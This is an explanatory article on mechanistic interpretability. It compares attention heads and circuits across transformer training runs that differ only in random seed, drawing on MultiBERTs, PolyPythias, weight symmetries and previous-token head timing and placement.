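# How attention heads and circuits differ between training runs that differ only in random seed

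## What a random seed changes, and what it means for two heads to be the same

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. The network's weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them over millions or billions of tokens. The random seed is a number that determines the random choices in a training run, including the starting weights. Training the same network twice on the same data with different seeds usually produces two models that predict text about equally well but have very different weights.

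Finding out whether the two models also work alike inside requires mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms of neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, points out that people specify how a network learns but not what it learns. Researchers therefore search trained networks for the components behind an ability and describe what each one does. Often they study only one trained copy. Comparing copies that differ only in seed shows how much of such a description follows from the architecture and the data, and how much from the random seed.

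### The parts of a transformer

A transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. The vector starts as an encoding of the token, and every layer reads from it and adds a result to it. At any depth, it is the sum of the original encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream does no computation itself, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a communication channel between layers.

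A layer usually consists of an MLP, which processes each position separately, and several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from earlier tokens to the current one. GPT-2 small, for example, has twelve heads per layer.

The query-key part sets where the head attends. The head multiplies the current position's vector by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and multiplies the vector of each position up to and including the current one by a matrix W_K to get a key. The dot product of a query and a key, divided by a constant, is the attention score of that pair of tokens. The softmax function then turns each query's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The table of these weights for a whole text, with one row per token, is the head's attention pattern.

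The output-value part sets what the head copies. The head multiplies each vector by a matrix W_V, averages the results according to the attention pattern, multiplies the average by a matrix W_O and adds the outcome to the residual stream at the current position. With x_i for the vector at position i and d for the length of the queries and keys (often 64 or 128), the whole head comes to two lines:

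A_ij = softmax over j of (x_i W_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ / √d)

output at i = Σ_j A_ij x_j W_V W_O

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in small two-layer models without MLPs. It continues repeated text, so after "a b c a b" it makes "c" more likely.

Two heads in different layers do this. The earlier one is a previous-token head, which at every position attends to the token just before and copies that token's identity forward. With the positions numbered 1 to 5, the residual stream then holds "b, preceded by a" at position 2, "c, preceded by b" at position 3 and "a, preceded by c" at position 4. The later one is the induction head. At position 5, its query encodes the current token, "b", while the key at each position encodes the token that came before. Only the key at position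 3 matches, so the head attends there, copies "c" and raises its probability. Without the previous-token head, the query "b" could only match another "b", at position 2, and copying from there would give "b" again.

One layer is not enough because, at the start, the vectors for "c" at position 3 and "b" at position 5 have nothing in common to match on. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives this reason and adds that induction heads are ordinary heads that learn the mechanism during training. The architecture doesn't reserve any particular head for either job, so chance affects which head learns each one.

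### What a seed sets

A seed can set the starting weights, the order of the training data and, if training uses dropout, which units are randomly switched off at each step. How close two seeds are in value doesn't matter, so runs with seeds 1 and 2 are no more alike than runs with seeds 1 and 5,000.

Studies differ in what they vary when they change the seed. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) retrained GPT-style models many times and describe a different seed as a different set of starting weights. In other studies, a new seed also reshuffles the data. If two runs differ in both, nobody can tell from those runs alone which one caused a difference between them. The field's terminology doesn't always distinguish the two. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) defines a model instance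 by its architecture, initial parameters and dataset. If this definition is read literally, two runs that start from the same weights and see the same data in a different order would count as one instance, though they would end with different weights.

### Why raw weights cannot be compared

Two models can compute exactly the same function with different weights, so we can't compare two runs by simply subtracting their weights. A layer with two heads is enough to show this.

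Let the residual stream be a single number at each position, so that W_Q and W_K are single numbers too. The attention score between two tokens is then the product W_Q × W_K times the two tokens' numbers. A head with a positive product favours tokens whose number has the same sign as the current one, and a head with a negative product favours the opposite sign. Now compare two runs:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average of the weights |
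|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | W_Q = 2, W_K = 3, product 6 | W_Q = −2, W_K = 2, product −4 | W_Q = 0, W_K = 2.5, product 0 |
| Head 2 | W_Q = 1, W_K = −4, product −4 | W_Q = 3, W_K = 2, product 6 | W_Q = 2, W_K = −1, product −2 |

Every weight differs between the runs, but each run has one head with product 6 and one with product −4. If the value and output weights have moved along with their heads, the two layers give identical outputs for every input. Even then, averaging the two runs' weights breaks the layer, because one head now spreads its attention evenly over all tokens and neither head favours tokens of the same sign any longer.

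The table reflects two separate freedoms. The first is the order of the heads. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so reordering the heads does not change the model's output as long as each head keeps its own four matrices. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists this permutation symmetry among the standard symmetries of transformers. GPT-2 small has twelve heads in each of its twelve layers, so the heads in each layer can be ordered in 479,001,600 ways.

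The second freedom is in the weights within each head. Attention scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_Q with W_Q M and W_K with W_K (M⁻¹)ᵀ leaves this product unchanged, because W_Q M M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ. W_V and W_O can be changed in the same way. For a head of width 64, M has 4,096 entries that can vary almost freely, so a continuous family of weight settings produces the same behavior.

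Even without the continuous changes, many different arrangements of the weights give the same output. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) counts the reorderings for two heads of width four. Each head has 24 orders for its query-key coordinates and 24 for its value coordinates, which makes 576 per head and 331,776 for the pair. Swapping the two heads doubles this to 663,552. But in a numerical check in the same paper, the output changed when a single coordinate was exchanged between the heads, or when the queries were reordered without their keys.

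The way a model encodes position can narrow the choice of M. Many models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, and most choices of M interfere with that rotation. However, *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that multiplying a head's queries and dividing its keys by the same positive number leaves the scores unchanged even under rotary encoding. The paper also notes that this rescaling can change how heads rank by the size of their gradients, the quantities that training uses to adjust weights, while their function stays the same.

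In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) averaged the weights of two versions of Pythia-160M, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was about 71 and 64 for the originals and about 36,000 for the average. When they aligned the two models before averaging, the average's perplexity was 73. The alignment used only changes of the kind just described, which leave each model's function the same, and the continuous ones were learned by gradient descent.

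This striking recovery does not show that the two models were the same all along. They differ in more than seed, since one was trained on data with duplicates removed. Li and Shen also tuned the alignment on WikiText, the collection of Wikipedia articles on which they measured perplexity. Some of the gain may come from adaptation to that text, since a blend of nine parts of one aligned model to one part of the other had a perplexity of 45, better than either original. A gap remained on other tests. On SciQ, a benchmark of science questions, the aligned average of the 410-million-parameter pair scored 60 per cent, against 81.5 per cent for an original model. Differences in labels and coordinates therefore account for much, but not all, of the apparent distance between two trained transformers.

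Researchers who want to compare heads across runs therefore need a description that these changes don't affect. One candidate is the pair of products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) treats these as the canonical description of a head because together they determine its behaviour completely. But both products depend on the coordinates of the residual stream, which can rotate from run to run. Attention patterns avoid this problem because their rows and columns are the tokens of a text, which is the same for both models. Bali and colleagues compare heads by their patterns for this reason. However, patterns omit the output-value part, so two heads can attend to the same places and copy different things.

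### Strong and weak universality

The universality hypothesis is that different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish strong and weak versions of the hypothesis. Strong universality means that all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. Weak universality means that the models share underlying principles, but each implements them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Their experiments on small networks that learn group operations favoured the weak version.

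Under the strong version, every run would form much the same set of induction heads, connected in the same way to previous-token heads at the same depth. Under the weak version, every run would complete repeated text by matching and copying, but the number of heads and their positions could vary between runs.

Differences that come only from the symmetries don't count as evidence against either version. For example, the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so it doesn't matter if head 3 of layer 5 in one run does what head 7 of layer 5 does in another. But if a job is done in layer 2 in one run and layer 5 in another, the difference is real, because a head in layer 5 can use the output of layer 4 and a head in layer 2 cannot.

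How similar two runs appear also depends on how researchers define what they are looking for. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) define induction heads by a behavioural test. They give the model a repeated sequence of random tokens, and count a head as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current one last time and makes that token more likely. They chose this test because analysing the weights becomes much harder in large models with MLPs. But Elhage and colleagues mention a second way to build an induction head when the residual stream carries information about position, so heads in two runs could both pass the test while using different mechanisms.

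### Five ways in which circuits can correspond

Trott responds to this ambiguity by proposing five axes for classifying the components of language models, instead of seeking a single verdict on whether two components are the same. Trott takes this approach from neurophysiology, where researchers classify cells by function, gene expression, timing and connections, even though individual nervous systems vary in how they work.

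Circuits in two runs can agree in function, meaning that some head in each run does the same job, wherever it sits. Trott considers this the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and probably the only strictly necessary condition. Circuits can also agree in timing, by appearing at the same stage of training, say after two billion tokens. They can agree in position, which may mean the same layer or the same relative depth, such as halfway up. They can agree in their relations to other parts, as when an induction head in each run depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Finally, they can agree in configuration, by occupying the same region of weight space or activation space. Comparing regions of weight space makes sense only after accounting for the symmetries.

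Circuits can match on some axes and not on others. In Trott's reading of earlier work, induction heads match well on four of five axes: function, timing, relations and relative position. Trott measured previous-token heads and found their timing much more regular than their location. Trott gives two reasons to compare all five axes rather than function alone. Agreement on more axes makes a match more credible, and a disagreement is informative when it goes with a known difference between the models. The first reason seems stronger for runs that differ only in seed, since the only known difference between them is a random number.

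### Why one run may not be enough

Some of the best-known circuits in language models come from a single training run. For example, researchers found a circuit in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "Mary and John went out; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Trott asks what we can conclude about other models from such a finding, and on what grounds. Without retrained copies, there is little evidence for any conclusion. Bali and colleagues warn that a circuit nobody has checked across runs may be an artefact of chance. They give the example of a model trained on data about a disease, where a doctor could mistake a circuit that arose from the random starting weights for an explanation of the disease.

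Some uses of interpretability do not require findings that apply across models. An auditor who wants to know how one deployed model works can use a circuit that exists only in that model, and if automated tools could find circuits quickly enough, researchers could analyse each new model from scratch. But the results for one model would not carry over to others. Chughtai and colleagues argue that if universality holds, what researchers learn from small models will transfer to the large ones people use, and if it fails, researchers should focus on scalable methods that work directly on the large models.

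So far, the evidence for choosing between these strategies comes from small models, because developers seldom release more than one run of a model and training many copies is expensive. Trott compares models with up to 410 million parameters, and Bali and colleagues compare models with up to 124 million, far fewer than models in commercial use have.

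## MultiBERTs and PolyPythias: the released sets of retrained models

Much of the research on differences between runs relies on two released sets of models. MultiBERTs, from 2021, contains 25 runs of BERT. PolyPythias, from 2025, adds 45 runs to the Pythia suite of GPT-style models. The test scores of both sets show how far runs can differ in behaviour, without any analysis of attention heads.

### Twenty-five runs of BERT

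BERT is a transformer that Google released in 2018. It learns to predict hidden tokens in a text from the tokens on both sides, so its heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. The standard version has twelve layers with twelve heads each. Thousands of papers report on BERT, and many examined the same released copy.

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) wanted to separate the properties of a single trained BERT model from those of the training procedure. They trained the same architecture 25 times on books and English Wikipedia, each time with new starting weights and a new order of training examples. Each run took two million steps and about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. For five of the runs, they also released 28 intermediate checkpoints, one every 20,000 steps up to step 200,000 and one every 100,000 steps after that.

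The original BERT, the copy that most researchers had studied, scored within the range of the 25 new runs on most tests. But it beat all of them at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than them at answering questions about a passage. Chance may not fully explain these differences, because Sellam and colleagues trained the new runs for longer and changed a few other settings.

Models from different runs also give different answers to individual questions. After fine-tuning (further training on a particular task), two models from the same pretraining run gave the same answer to 93.6 per cent of questions in MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Two models from different pretraining runs agreed on 90.1 per cent. The gap was wider on questions where words shared by the two sentences suggest the wrong answer, with 88.3 per cent agreement within a run and 81.9 per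 cent between runs.

### The multi-bootstrap

An average over 25 runs is uncertain for two reasons: another 25 runs would give different scores, and so would another set of test questions. The multi-bootstrap, a statistical method that Sellam and colleagues released with the models, estimates both kinds of uncertainty at once. Suppose three runs answer four questions, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

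| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Question 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Question 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The runs score 75, 75 and 25 per cent, which gives an average of 58 per cent. The method then works as follows:

1. Draw three runs at random, with replacement, so that the same run can come up more than once. Say the draw gives run 1, run 1 and run 3.
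2. Draw four questions in the same way. Say the draw gives questions 1, 2, 2 and 4.
3. Score the drawn runs on the drawn questions. Run 1 now gets 100 per cent and run 3 gets 50 per cent, so the average is 83 per cent.
4. Repeat the first three steps many times. In their own analyses, Sellam and colleagues used 1,000 repetitions.

The spread of these averages around 58 per cent approximates how far the original average is likely to be from the average over unlimited runs and questions.

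To compare two training methods, researchers compute the difference between their scores in every repetition. The p-value for an improvement is the share of repetitions in which the supposedly better method scores worse. If the second method builds on the runs of the first, both use the same draw of runs, so that the random variation they share cancels out. Sellam and colleagues used this paired test to check whether two million training steps are better than one million. Across five runs, the average on MNLI rose only from 83.7 to 84.4 per cent, and the resampled averages for the two lengths overlapped heavily. But nearly every paired difference was positive, and the p-value was below 0.001. When the two sets of runs are unrelated, researchers draw runs separately for each set and use the same draw of test questions for both.

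Resampling only the runs or only the test items can make an effect look clearer than it is. In a comparison of two ways to reduce gender bias in BERT, the p-value was 0.005 when Sellam and colleagues resampled only the runs, 0.053 when they resampled only the test items, and 0.132 when they resampled both.

The method is less reliable with few runs. Its mathematical guarantee holds as the numbers of runs and questions grow, and resampling ten runs cannot produce a kind of run that is not among them.

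### A bias score that depends on the run

The main example in *The MultiBERTs* measures gender bias in coreference, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Sellam and colleagues trained a small coreference classifier on top of each BERT run, leaving BERT's weights fixed. They tested it on Winogender, a set of sentences about 60 occupations with male, female and neutral pronouns. The bias score is the correlation, across occupations, between the classifier's gender preference and the gender balance in US employment statistics. A score of zero means the classifier's preferences do not follow those statistics.

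Accuracy hardly varied between runs (62.6 ± 1.2 per cent), but the bias score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Some of that variation came from the classifiers, which have random seeds of their own, so Sellam and colleagues trained five classifiers for each BERT run and averaged their scores. The averages for the 25 runs were 0.45 ± 0.11. They then averaged random groups of five scores, regardless of run, which gave 0.45 ± 0.05. If the pretraining seed did not matter, the averages for the runs would have varied about as little as those for the random groups. If both figures are standard deviations, random grouping accounts for only about a fifth of the variance between runs.

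As a further check, they trained 25 classifiers on each of five BERT runs. Four of the runs had fairly similar scores, but seed 1 averaged 0.571, compared with 0.368 for seed 0 (p = 0.009). This p-value probably overstates the evidence, because they already knew seed 1 was unusual when they ran the test, and five runs allow ten possible pairs. The comparison across all 25 runs does not have this problem.

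Sellam and colleagues also tested a remedy for gender bias by training each run for another 50,000 steps on text in which they had randomly swapped "he" and "she" and similar words. The average bias score fell by 0.162 (p = 0.001), and most runs improved. But the scores after treatment ranged from 0.0 to 0.4 and overlapped with the scores before it. A researcher who compared one treated run with a different, untreated run could have concluded that the remedy made the bias worse.

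### Syntactic attention in several BERT runs

Several BERT runs also allow a first comparison of attention. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studied heads that follow grammar, such as a head that links verbs to their objects. For each head, the researchers predicted that a word depends grammatically on whichever other word has the strongest attention to or from it. They kept the most accurate head for each type of grammatical relation, and used the overall share of correct predictions as the model's syntactic attention score. Because any of BERT's 144 heads can be the most accurate, the score shows whether a run has heads for these roles, but not where they are.

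In three runs that Chen and colleagues trained themselves, the score rose sharply at a consistent point, during a steep fall in the loss that took 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Accuracy on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, jumped soon after. Later in training, the score was steadier in some runs than in others. The five MultiBERTs runs with intermediate checkpoints fit this pattern but can't confirm the timing, because their first checkpoint after the start is at step 20,000, when the rise was already over.

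Chen and colleagues then compared the 25 finished MultiBERTs. Runs with higher syntactic attention scores had neither a lower loss nor better grammar. They report R² values of −2,821 and −317, which are hard to interpret because an ordinary straight-line fit has an R² between 0 and 1 on the data used to fit it. Their plots of the individual runs support the claim better.

Chen and colleagues got a different result when they trained new BERT runs with a penalty on attention between grammatically related words. After 100,000 steps, these runs averaged 67 per cent on BLiMP, against 74 per cent for normal runs, and their loss was higher. The researchers acknowledge that the penalty could have harmed something else as well. Rewarding this attention instead left accuracy at 74 per cent and made the loss worse.

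Chen and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain amount of syntactic attention and gains nothing from more, which would make these results compatible. Perhaps all 25 MultiBERTs had enough, so the remaining differences between them did not matter. Comparing runs can therefore fail to reveal that a component is important if every run has learned it well enough.

### Fifty runs of Pythia

Unlike BERT, the Pythia models predict the next token, as GPT models do. They learn from the Pile, a collection of mainly English text, and see about 300 billion tokens during training. The original suite had a single run for each size and dataset. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added nine runs at each of the five smallest sizes, which makes ten runs per size:

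| Size (parameters) | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 31 million | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| 70 million | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| 160 million | 12 | 12 | 144 |
| 410 million | 24 | 16 | 384 |

Each run has 154 checkpoints: the untrained model, ten from the first 512 steps, and one for every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. A step covers about two million tokens. Researchers can therefore follow a head through training in each of the ten runs, but can do so only roughly in the five BERT runs that have 28 checkpoints each.

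The suite stops at 410 million parameters because of the cost of training. Another group has trained ten runs of a seven-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, but van der Wal and colleagues point out that its checkpoints are not public. Outside researchers therefore cannot repeat their comparisons of heads on that model.

### What the Pythia seed changes

In the 45 new runs, the seed changes both the starting weights and how the training data is arranged. The training software shuffles the documents, then packs them into sequences of 2,049 tokens. A different shuffle puts different documents next to each other, so each run trains on different sequences, not just the same sequences in a different order. The usual term, "data order", understates this change, so van der Wal and colleagues use "batch composition". The model card for EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1* links to a separate file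 of shuffled data for each seed.

Later users often describe the runs more loosely. Trott and *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how attention heads handle ambiguous words, both describe them as different seeds trained on the same data. The runs do share the same text collection, but readers could take this to mean that they saw identical batches and differed only in their starting weights. The documentation of the original suite makes this mistake easier to make. On the card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped*, for example, the developers write that all models saw the same data in the same order, but they are referring to the original models of different sizes, not the new seeds.

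EleutherAI has also released six 160-million-parameter runs that vary the starting weights and the data separately. According to the notes in the *PolyPythias* collection, three differ from the original run only in the data seed, and three only in the seed for the starting weights. If a head's place depends mainly on the starting weights, the three runs with new data seeds should have it in the same place as the original.

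The *PolyPythias* paper lists these six runs, but its analyses cover the other fifty. Earlier work cited in *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) offers some evidence from fine-tuning, where the two factors contributed equally to the variation in performance. But fine-tuning starts from a trained model, and only a small added part has random weights, so the balance may not be the same when a whole model starts from random weights.

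At the two smallest sizes, the original Pythia run may differ from the nine new runs in its data as well as its seed. Van der Wal and colleagues count the original run as the tenth seed, "seed 0", and describe all runs as trained on the standard Pile. But EleutherAI describes the original 14-million-parameter model as trained only on a version of the Pile without duplicate documents. The same may be true of the original 31-million-parameter model, because the collection lists a model without duplicates at that size too. Researchers can avoid the issue by comparing only the nine new runs, as *Start Making Sense(s)* does for the 14-million-parameter model.

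### Similar scores from different answers

Van der Wal and colleagues tested the runs on eight standard benchmarks. On four of them, models of every size do about as well as random guessing, so those scores are of little use for judging stability. On the other four, which cover science questions, everyday physics and predicting the last word of a passage, runs of the same size usually score close together. The paper shows the spread mostly as shaded bands in plots. A run counts as an outlier if its score is more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. Only two of the fifty runs were outliers, both with 410 million parameters. Few runs are therefore unusual for their size, but the outlier count doesn't measure how wide the normal spread is.

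Small models that differ only in seed can have similar overall accuracy and still answer many questions differently. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's answers with those of seed 0 using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two runs always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. At the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, chance agreement is 25 per cent, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to about 62 per cent of the questions.

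Agreement was higher early in training, with a kappa of about 0.7 around step 1,000. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect this is because the models all begin with the same wrong default answers. Agreement fell to its final level by about step 10,000, while the models were learning most of what the benchmarks test.

Gender bias scores varied widely between the Pythia runs, as they did for BERT, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to small and unreliable benchmarks rather than real differences between the models. The BERT result is more convincing because the repeated classifiers gave an estimate of how much of the variation was noise.

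### What probes find in the Pythia runs

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property of a text from a model's internal vectors. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven properties, including parts of speech, grammatical relations, names and sentiment. Each probe took a weighted mix of the vectors from all layers as input and learned the weights along with the classification.

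The probes' scores began to improve around step 1,000 and had mostly settled by step 10,000, in much the same way in every run. The curves were also similar across model sizes, with average correlations between 0.94 and 0.99 for the paper's three measures. One measure is the angle between what a probe reads at one checkpoint and at the next. A large angle means that training is still rearranging the information in the model. The angles grew until about step 1,000, stayed level until about step 10,000, and then shrank to around 20 degrees by the end of training.

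Van der Wal and colleagues' probes extract the same information about equally well, and at about the same time, in every run. This supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that the representations remain similar across seeds. They measured the angles between checkpoints within one run, not between runs. Each probe learns its own mix of layers, so two runs could get the same score while keeping the information at different depths. The probes also don't identify which heads put the information in the representations.

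### Training maps and the two failed runs

Van der Wal and colleagues tracked the weights themselves by computing 14 statistics for each checkpoint, such as the average size of the weights and how much they vary. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which represents a series of measurements as a sequence of a few hidden states. They used five states and called each run's path through them a training map, which shows when the run passed from one state to the next.

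Most runs went through the five states in order, without returning to an earlier one. At 160 million parameters, the four transitions came at about steps 2,000, 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000, with standard deviations of less than 2,000 steps. At 410 million parameters, the timing of the first three transitions varied by more than 20,000 steps, even with the two outliers excluded. The largest models in the suite were the least regular, and van der Wal and colleagues leave the reason for future work. The maps can't show whether the same heads have the same functions in each run, because most of the 14 statistics don't change when heads within a layer are swapped.

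The two outliers are seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters. Their training loss had spikes, and their accuracy dropped sharply. On the training maps, both entered the third state early, skipped the fourth, jumped to the fifth and then fell back to earlier states. The singular values of a weight matrix measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. Their variance rose during the jump, then fell steeply as performance collapsed.

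These measurements do not explain why the two runs failed. Both used the same code, text collection and settings as the eight stable runs, which suggests that the cause was their starting weights, data order or both. Nobody has released runs of this size that vary the two separately.

The maps of the two runs became abnormal long before their test scores fell, so such maps might give an early warning. Van der Wal and colleagues tried to predict each run's final accuracy from the number of checkpoints it spent in each state. The R² was 0.99 at 410 million parameters but only 0.03 at 160 million. With ten runs per size, the 0.99 probably reflects little more than the gap between two failed runs and eight normal ones. The prediction also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to be reliable, and stopping a bad run that late would save little compute.

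Seeds 3 and 4 make up a fifth of the runs at the largest size. If an attention head role is missing or appears late in either run, the cause may be the failed training rather than ordinary variation between seeds. Studies that use all ten runs should therefore report their results with and without these two.

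## Previous-token heads in the Pythia runs: regular in timing, irregular in place

Trott used the Pythia checkpoints to compare when and where different runs form previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. Even very small models should learn this role, because it is simple and the latest word is often a good clue to the next. Trott argues that a simple role in closely related models is the right place to start, even if it makes the test easy, because if findings carry over between models at all, they should do so here.

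Trott examined the nine new runs at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), 36 in all, at 16 checkpoints each. Twelve of the checkpoints come from the first 1,000 steps, and the last three are steps 50,000, 100,000 and 143,000. The paper lists step 1,000 twice, so it is unclear which step the remaining checkpoint comes from. The test sentences came from the Natural Stories Corpus, which contains ten English stories of about 1,000 words each.

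### How the score works

For a sentence of n tokens, the score of head h is the average attention from each token to the one before it:

R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n

The sum starts at the second token because the first has nothing before it. Suppose a head has the following attention pattern for the sentence "Dogs chase red balls", with one token per word. Each row shows where one token attends:

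| | Dogs | chase | red | balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1 | | | |
| chase | **0.7** | 0.3 | | |
| red | 0.1 | **0.8** | 0.1 | |
| balls | 0.04 | 0.03 | **0.9** | 0.03 |

The score is (0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly would have 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 in the same three cells, for a score of 0.36. That baseline falls as sentences get longer, to about 0.14 for 20 tokens. Every run is scored on the same sentences, so the effect of length does not bias the comparison between runs.

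For the timing results, Trott took the highest score of any head in a run at each checkpoint. The resulting curve shows how strongly the best head attends to the previous token, but not which head it is. In *Position* (2026), Biderman, Khan and colleagues point out that researchers who study a phenomenon across seeds implicitly treat seed-specific details as noise. Taking the maximum explicitly treats the head's identity as noise.

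### Timing

In all four model sizes, the best head's score began to climb at around step 1,000, after about two billion tokens. Trott fitted a single smooth curve to the data from all 36 runs, using only the logarithm of the training step as input. The curve had an R² of 0.95, so the step alone accounts for most of the variation, regardless of seed or model size. On this curve, the rise begins between steps 512 and 2,000. The choice of text made little difference to the timing. When Trott plotted the 14-million-parameter runs separately for each story, the rise always began around step 1,000.

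Trott also computed the correlation between the curves of every pair of runs. It averaged 0.99 for runs of the same size and 0.95 for runs of different sizes. But curves that start flat and end high will correlate strongly even if they rise at different checkpoints. If one run jumped from zero to its full score at the twelfth of 16 checkpoints and another did so at the thirteenth, their correlation would still be 0.86. An average of 0.95 is therefore weaker evidence of similar timing than it seems, while 0.99 is hard to reach unless most runs rise at the same checkpoints. At least one pair of same-size runs must still have had a correlation of about 0.9 or lower, because the reported standard deviation of 0.04 would otherwise be impossible with an average so close to 1.

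The checkpoint spacing also limits how precisely we can time the onset. The Pythia suite has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 2,000, so we can't tell a head that forms at step 1,100 from one that forms at step 1,900. "The same time" here means the same interval, and each of these intervals is about as long as all the training before it.

Part of the regularity may come from the training recipe. All the runs use the same learning-rate schedule, which starts with weight updates near zero and increases their size during a warm-up period. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), who followed the Pythia recipe for some of their models in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, report a warm-up of 1,430 steps. Previous-token heads thus appear around when updates reach full size. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence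 and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, warn that the warm-up may distort conclusions about this early period. The seed still has little effect on timing under this recipe, but another recipe could shift the onset in every run. Similarly, in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), the timing of induction heads depended on batch size and context length but barely varied across three seeds.

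Runs that acquire the same head role at the same time can still make different predictions. Fehlauer and colleagues measured how much the predicted probabilities differ between five Pythia runs of each size. Up to about step 256, the runs grew more alike because all of them were learning how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, when previous-token heads form, the runs' predictions diverged sharply as they began to use context, even though each run was improving. After step 2,000, the larger models slowly became more similar again, but the smallest hardly did.

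### Larger models start earlier and peak higher

The differences between sizes were small but systematic. Trott defined the onset as the first checkpoint at which the slope of the best score against the logarithm of the step exceeded a threshold, and averaged the result over a range of thresholds. Larger models had an earlier onset, a steeper rise and a higher peak. The peak score, on a scale from 0 to 1, increased by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters.

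Taking the maximum could produce some of this effect. The smallest model has 24 heads and the largest has 384, and the highest of 384 scores will tend to be above the highest of 24 even if individual heads learn in the same way. But having more heads may also help the model learn. Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial tasks and found that adding heads consistently lowered the final loss. They suggest that each head is an independent chance to find a useful attention pattern. Comparing the average or median head across sizes would help separate the two explanations. Comparisons between seeds don't have this problem, because runs of the same size have the same number of heads.

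### Place

The heads' location was less regular than their timing. In the 14-million-parameter models, which have six layers, the strongest previous-token heads tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others. Across the four model sizes, Trott found only a weak tendency for the strongest heads to be in the middle layers. Heads in later layers attended less to the previous token on average.

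The difference between layers 3 and 4 matters because induction heads can only use previous-token heads in earlier layers. If the only previous-token head is in layer 3, induction heads can form in layers 4, 5 and 6, but if it is in layer 4, they can form only in layers 5 and 6. Trott suggests that training may have several stable outcomes for the previous-token role, and that the seed helps determine which one a run reaches.

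However, two features of the method could make the location look more variable than it is. A run with a score of 0.80 in layer 4 and 0.79 in layer 3 would count as a layer 4 run, though it has a good previous-token head in both. The results also depend on the choice of score. When Trott instead divided each head's attention to the previous token by its attention to the current token, the timing results stayed essentially the same, but the positional results changed. For example, a head with 0.8 on the previous token and 0.1 on the current one has a ratio of 8, while a head with 0.4 and 0.02 has a ratio of 20. The first head has the higher original score but the lower ratio, so the two measures could select heads in different layers.

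Trott's nine runs at 410 million parameters include seeds 3 and 4, the two whose training became unstable. This is a bigger concern for the location results than for the timing results, because Trott measured location at the final checkpoint, after the instability.

### Heads that connect "lamb" with "marinated"

Previous-token heads have about the simplest role a head can have. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott looked for heads with a more specialised role, which attend from an ambiguous noun to the word that settles its meaning. That word often comes just before the noun. For example, "marinated lamb" is food and "friendly lamb" is an animal.

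To measure how well a model separates a word's meanings, they used 504 sentence pairs such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". For each pair, they computed the distance between the model's internal vectors for the noun in the two sentences, then checked how well these distances predicted people's ratings of how related the two uses are. The R² was 0.15 for the original Pythia-14M and 0.52 for Pythia-410M, compared with 0.64 for agreement between people. Pythia-14M had almost reached its final score by step 2,000.

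Two heads in layer 3 of Pythia-14M, which Rivière and Trott call (3,1) and (3,2), stood out because their attention to the disambiguating word rose along with the model's performance. By the end of training, head (3,2) gave that word 76 per cent of its attention on average. But the word always came directly before the noun, so an ordinary previous-token head would also have attended to it strongly.

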